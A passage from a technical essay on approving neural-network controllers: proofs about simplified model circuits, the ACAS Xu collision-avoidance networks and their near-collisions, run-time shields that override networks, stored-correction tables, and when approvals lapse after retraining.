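Somani next searched a model about the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, for small circuits that did these jobs perfectly. A circuit with 17 connections closed quotations correctly in 511 of 512 new prompts. The only circuit that chose the right closing bracket in all 512 contained all 144 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

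So Somani rebuilt part of the model, removing the normalisation steps, which are hard to encode for a solver, and replacing two attention heads with short explicit programs. Somani then adjusted only the weights attached to those programs. The final quotation circuit has three connections, and the proof covers 1,280 listed prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark. Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 would be enough to check its choices. But the proof also shows that small disturbances to the circuit's final internal values can't change those choices.

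The proof applies to a rebuilt model, not the original. In Somani's words, "we must build the object we can verify". Even then, the proof doesn't fully describe the rebuilt model. With both programs switched off, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way of doing the task that the three-connection circuit leaves out. Somani also reports a counterexample outside the listed prompts.

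An approval based on this proof would support deploying the rebuilt model, which performs slightly worse than the original. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 24.67 to 25.57 when the programs replaced the attention heads.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table. For each of 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds and other measurements, the table scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The table takes up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

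Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The designers had reasons to trust the table, but the aircraft would fly with the networks. A surrogate tree reverses the roles, because the tree imitates the network, but the question is still whether the reasons for trusting the approved model also apply to the deployed one.

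A single 2.4-megabyte network chose a different action than the table did in 2.02% of states. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed from the table in more than 6%. To speed up the calculation, Julian and colleagues then divided the job among 45 smaller networks. But as *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out, the networks were so complex that nobody had proved they would always prevent a collision.

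Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, looked for such a proof in closed loop. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near-collision as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. From every possible near-collision, they worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks could have led the aircraft there. They rounded the states to a grid to make the number of cases finite.

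The backward search usually found a near-collision within a minute, and replaying the encounters without rounding confirmed them. In one encounter, an intruder flying about ten times as fast as the aircraft approached from behind. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back, and the two came within 254 feet. Random simulation was much worse at finding extreme cases. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, while the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

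Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to networks that receive rounded inputs, so it would cover a deployed system only if that system rounded its inputs the same way.

These near-collisions show that the networks were unsafe, but not that compression made them so, because Bak and Tran did not replay the encounters on the original table. In Julian and colleagues' earlier simulation of 10 million encounters with sensor noise, the table had 1.47 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and their final networks had 1.45. Those overall rates don't show what the table would have done in Bak and Tran's encounters. In one of those, the networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within the system's range of 60,760 feet, and it was already too late, so the table might have failed as well.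 Bak and Tran published the starting states, so anyone with the table used for training could replay the encounters on it.

The rates also mean that the table does not meet the margin condition over its full operating range, at least when the sensors are noisy. Networks that copied the table perfectly would have had the same near-collisions.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the publicly available networks with lookup tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables advised "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where they advised a turn. Some of this gap may come from a version mismatch between the networks and the tables. The five tables have nearly 90 million states each, whereas Julian and colleagues describe 120 million in total, and the large network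 in that earlier paper matched 90% to 94% of its own table's turns.

They also found that several properties other researchers had proved for some of the networks were false for the tables.

Boniol and colleagues then avoided approximation by converting each table into a binary decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that identical branches are stored only once. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables in every listed state, so any property of the tables' advice also holds for the diagrams, without a margin or a fidelity score. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes instead of 944. However, the diagrams don't keep the scores for the options that were not chosen, and the system needs those scores when there is more than one intruder. The diagrams are also far too large to read (one has 483,638 nodes), so reviewers would have to rely on software to check them.

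## Making the approved tree binding when the system runs

A proof that the network stays close to the tree must cover every state in a region before deployment. A run-time check is easier because it covers one state at a time. If the network outputs an action that breaks the approved rules, a checked component can override it. The approved model then restricts what the network can do, even if it describes the network poorly.

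### A program that can overrule the network

The run-time shield built by Zhu and colleagues works this way. Their main example is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of its angle η and its angular velocity ω. The method has four steps:

1. **Synthesis.** The software starts from a template, action = θ₁η + θ₂ω, and searches for values of θ₁ and θ₂ that bring the program's actions close to the network's in the states the program visits. Reaching an unsafe state carries a large penalty. For the pendulum, the search gave −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright.
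2. **Proof.** A solver looks for a polynomial E that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. The states where E is zero or negative then form an invariant, a set that the program never leaves.
3. **Repair.** If the solver finds no such polynomial, the software halves the range of starting states and tries again. It then adds more programs until their invariants cover all the starting states. A pendulum with a stricter limit on its angle needed three programs.
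4. **Run time.** At each decision, the shield uses a model of the environment to predict the next state under the network's action. If that state is in the invariant, the network acts. Otherwise the program acts.

The argument is an induction over decisions, as with the safety margin. At each decision, the shield either allows an action that the model predicts will keep the system in the invariant, or uses the program, which provably keeps it there.

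Suppose the hospital wants its corridor robot never to hit a stationary obstacle. The approved program brakes, slowing the robot by 1 metre per second every second. A robot moving at v metres per second needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the invariant is the set of states in which the obstacle is at least that far away. At 1 metre per second, that distance is 0.5 metres.

The robot makes a decision every tenth of a second. With an obstacle 0.62 metres away, the network proposes driving on. The predicted distance is 0.52 metres, so the shield allows it. At the next decision the network proposes driving on again, but the predicted distance is now 0.42 metres. The program brakes instead, and the robot stops 2 centimetres short of the obstacle.

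This argument doesn't depend on fidelity. If the network drives on in 99% of recorded states, a program that always brakes has a fidelity of 1% but still works as a shield. The shielded network could even choose its actions at random without hitting anything. Zhu and colleagues make their programs resemble the network so that the shield interrupts it less often.

Safety depends instead on the program, the invariant and the environment model. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs a full metre to stop, and the shield will let the network drive it into the obstacle at about 0.7 metres per second. The shield will also fail if a sensor misses a drip stand. Zhu and colleagues allow for random disturbances when proving the program safe, but their published pseudocode checks only one predicted next state, and a gust of wind could push the system into a different one. The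 check would have to cover every state that a permitted disturbance could produce.

Reviewers therefore no longer need to ask how closely the program resembles the network, but they do need to check whether the model's assumptions hold in the corridor. Being able to read the program helps less than one might expect. The pendulum's action formula is short, but one invariant for the stricter pendulum begins 17533η⁴ + 13732η³ω and continues for another eleven terms. A person can't judge that by eye, so reviewers have to rely on the solver.

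### How often the shield intervenes

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 simulated control systems, running each one 1,000 times for 5,000 steps each time. In seven of them the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows the other eight. The last two columns give the average number of steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

| System | Failed runs without shield | Interventions with shield | Extra computing time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
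|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

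The shields prevented every failure. Each system made 5 million decisions. The oscillator's shield intervened in 1.9% of them, and the other shields in less than 0.04%. About a quarter of that shield's interventions on the oscillator were unnecessary. In the eight-car platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row.

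These results show that the method works when the model is right. The simulator and the shield seem to use the same equations, so the results provide little evidence of how the method performs when the model is wrong.

### Faster shields

Evaluating a long polynomial at every step takes time and memory. In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) use a test that needs much less of both. Their shield, Aegis, calculates the action of a simple linear program and compares it with the network's. For one pendulum, the program takes over whenever the two actions differ by more than 0.22.

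On eight control systems, Aegis and shields built with the older method both prevented all failures. Aegis added less than half as much running time, used about a quarter of the memory, and intervened an average of 313 times per 1,000 runs, compared with 473 for the older method.

The guarantee is weaker, though. Shi and colleagues use a linear approximation of the system to prove that the linear program is safe when it acts alone. They choose the threshold in simulation, looking for a value that gives few failures and few unnecessary interventions. Aegis allows only actions within 0.22 of the program's, but nobody has proved that all such actions are safe. When they picked thresholds at random, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 failed, compared with 79 for the networks without a shield. A thousand runs without a failure are good evidence of safety but not proof, since they show with 95% confidence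 that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

Two papers from November 2026 describe ways to reduce the work done at run time. One of them, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describes a method that finds the regions where a controller fails a safety check, builds overrides for those regions into the controller, and checks the repaired controller again. Developers deploy the same controller that passed the final check, and no separate backup has to run.

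*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) presents a method that repairs the safety proof once for each new obstacle, whereas a shield has to intervene every time the system meets that obstacle. In one test of 200 runs, the repair method took 95.7 seconds in total and succeeded every time, while shielding took 573.2 seconds and succeeded in 97% of runs.

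### Acting on disagreement

A simpler option for developers who have a surrogate tree but no invariant is to run the tree beside the network, compare the two actions at every step, and intervene when they differ.

This rule would catch the error with the drip stand, because the tree outputs "stop" while the network's output is to keep driving. But it can't catch mistakes that both models make. If neither responds to a glass door, their outputs agree and the system drives into it.

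It would also raise many alarms. With a disagreement rate of 2% and 200 decisions per run, it would average 0.02 × 200 = 4 alarms per run. If disagreements were independent, fewer than 2% of runs would have none. They probably come in clusters, which would leave more runs free of alarms and raise the average in the others above four. Many alarms would come from harmless differences, and some from errors in the tree. Hospital staff would probably soon start ignoring them.

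The developers also have to decide what happens after an alarm. If the tree takes over and the models choose from a list of actions, the network has no effect, because the system takes the tree's action whether or not the models agree. Aegis avoids this problem because its actions are numbers, so the network can still choose any action within the threshold.

A one-sided rule, under which the robot stops if either model outputs "stop", is more useful. The tree outputs "stop" for every obstacle nearer than 2 metres, so the robot stops for all of them, whatever the network outputs. This guarantees the approved property without any fidelity measurement, and the network still steers the robot whenever the tree does not output "stop". The drawback is that the robot stops more often. The network outputs "stop" for a wide bed 3 metres away and the tree outputs "stop" for a drip stand, so the combined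 system stops for both.

This works because stopping is usually safe in a corridor, but a drone in the air or a controller balancing a pole has to keep choosing actions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods, points out that run-time assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, not just an alarm.

The backup also has to take over early enough. A robot rolling down a ramp at 2.5 metres per second needs 3.1 metres to stop if braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second. An alarm 2 metres from the drip stand comes too late, even though the tree is right to output "stop". The invariant in Zhu and colleagues' design deals with this problem by having the shield intervene while the program can still keep the system safe.

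### Keeping part of the original table

A hybrid design for ACAS Xu uses a network for most states and keeps the approved lookup table's entries for the rest.

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues divide the possible states into boxes whose corners are table entries. For each box, verification software checks that the network can only give advice that the table also gives in that box. If the software can't confirm this, the developers store the table entries for that box. During a flight, a small module checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network. The researchers tested the design on 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft flying at fixed speeds.

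Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, use a simpler procedure on two open-source systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. They run the trained network on every state in the table and store the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. The networks were right in 99.65% of states for the system that advises turns, and in 97.77% for the one that advises climbing or descending. The remaining 2.23% in the second system is about 810,000 states, and storing them takes up 99.4% of that system's memory.

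The combined system matches the table in every listed state, however bad the network is. A worse network requires more stored corrections, so fidelity affects memory use but not correctness. However, a real aircraft is usually between listed states. Christensen and colleagues round its state to the nearest listed one, while the original systems interpolate between the table's scores, so the two could give different advice. The older box design does check the states in between. Any mistakes in the table carry over to both designs.

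The same arrangement makes little sense for a surrogate tree. If the developers stored the tree's action wherever the network disagreed, the system would match the tree in every listed state, and the network would again be redundant. ACAS Xu uses the network because the approved table is too big to deploy, but a tree that reviewers can read is already small enough to deploy.

### Deploying the tree itself

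If the hospital installs the tree, the approval applies directly to the installed system, because the reviewers have read the rules that will control the robot. Rudin's objection to explanations that differ from their models also no longer applies. The reviewers still have to find out whether the rules work in the corridor, and the developers have to show that the installed code matches the approved tree.

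Boniol and colleagues addressed the second problem by converting the ACAS Xu tables into exact decision diagrams. Their generated code runs to about 1.5 million lines, and they checked it against every entry in the tables. They report that a network with stored corrections needs at least 65 megabytes of memory per table, while a diagram needs less than 3. On a desktop computer, a diagram averaged 0.45 microseconds per decision, compared with 1.58 for the networks. These results remove most of the reason to use a network for encounters with one intruder.

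In other cases, running the program alone reduces performance. In all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' systems, the program took longer to settle than the shielded network. The difference was negligible for a DC motor (12.2 steps versus 11.9), but the self-driving car took 3.5 times as long under the program. A hospital might accept a slower robot in exchange for a simpler approval, but a power company might not accept slower control of its grid.

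The tree should be compared with the shielded network, because an unshielded network doesn't offer the same safety. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to settle, the networks with Aegis took 23.6, and the linear programs alone took 25.1, so shielding removed almost all of the networks' advantage. This is surprising, since Aegis intervened only about once every three runs, and Shi and colleagues explain it only as a general trade-off between safety and stability. But a developer who saw similar figures should ask whether the network is still worth keeping.

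### When an approval lapses

Developers retrain networks to fix faults or to add new data, and a fidelity score for the old network doesn't apply to the new one. Suppose the tree matched the old network in 98% of the test states, and the new network matches the old one in 99% of them. The tree's fidelity to the new network on those states could then be anywhere from 97% to 99%. The 1% of states in which the network's action changed might include every emergency. Because the new network acts differently, it may also reach states that the old test set doesn't contain.

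How much of an approval survives depends on the design.

| Design | After the network is retrained | After the operating conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve the tree, the network runs alone | Measure fidelity again | Measure fidelity again and recheck the tree |
| Proved run-time shield | The proof still holds, but interventions may increase | Recheck the model, and build a new shield if it is wrong |
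| Robot stops if either model outputs "stop" | The stopping rule still holds, but stops may increase | Recheck the rule and whether stopping is safe |
| Network with stored corrections | Find and store the new network's errors | Recheck the approved table |
| Tree runs alone | No effect | Recheck the tree |

A shield still works after the main controller is retrained because, as *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes, its interventions don't depend on how the controller was trained. Retraining does make stored corrections out of date, because they list the errors of one particular network. A retrained network might be more accurate overall but wrong in states that the old list omits.

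Changed conditions affect every design, though a new shield can be fairly quick to build. Zhu and colleagues tested existing networks under new conditions by lengthening a pole, making a pendulum heavier or longer, or putting an obstacle in a car's way. Building a new shield took between 239 and 581 seconds, while training each of those networks had taken at least 1,500 seconds. With the new obstacle, the car's network failed in 203 of 1,000 runs without a shield. The new shield prevented all these failures, but it intervened 108,320 times.

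An approval should therefore be specific enough for someone to tell when it has stopped applying. For the corridor robot, it should name:

- **The network.** A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of weights, identifies the exact version. The approval should also cover the software that prepares the sensor readings. A compressed copy of the network counts as a different network.
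- **The tree and its role.** The same tree might describe the network, restrict it or replace it, and each role needs different evidence.
- **The states tested.** This means how the developers generated them, how many were independent, and how many disagreements they found.
- **The conditions of use.** These include the robot's top speed, the types of obstacle and the floor surface. For a shield, they also include the assumptions in its model, such as a minimum braking power.

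Christensen and colleagues publish each of their systems with a manifest, a file that lists the inputs the system covers. A robot could similarly enforce some of the conditions it was approved for, for example by staying within the approved speed. It can't as easily check others, such as whether the hospital has bought a new kind of furniture, so somebody at the hospital has to be responsible for reporting them.

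Logging interventions can help, because a sudden rise suggests that the network or its surroundings have changed. But if the shield's model is wrong, there may be no such warning. If the cleaners start using a more slippery floor polish and the robot can no longer brake at 1 metre per second every second, the approval is no longer valid, even though the network, the program and the number of interventions have not changed.
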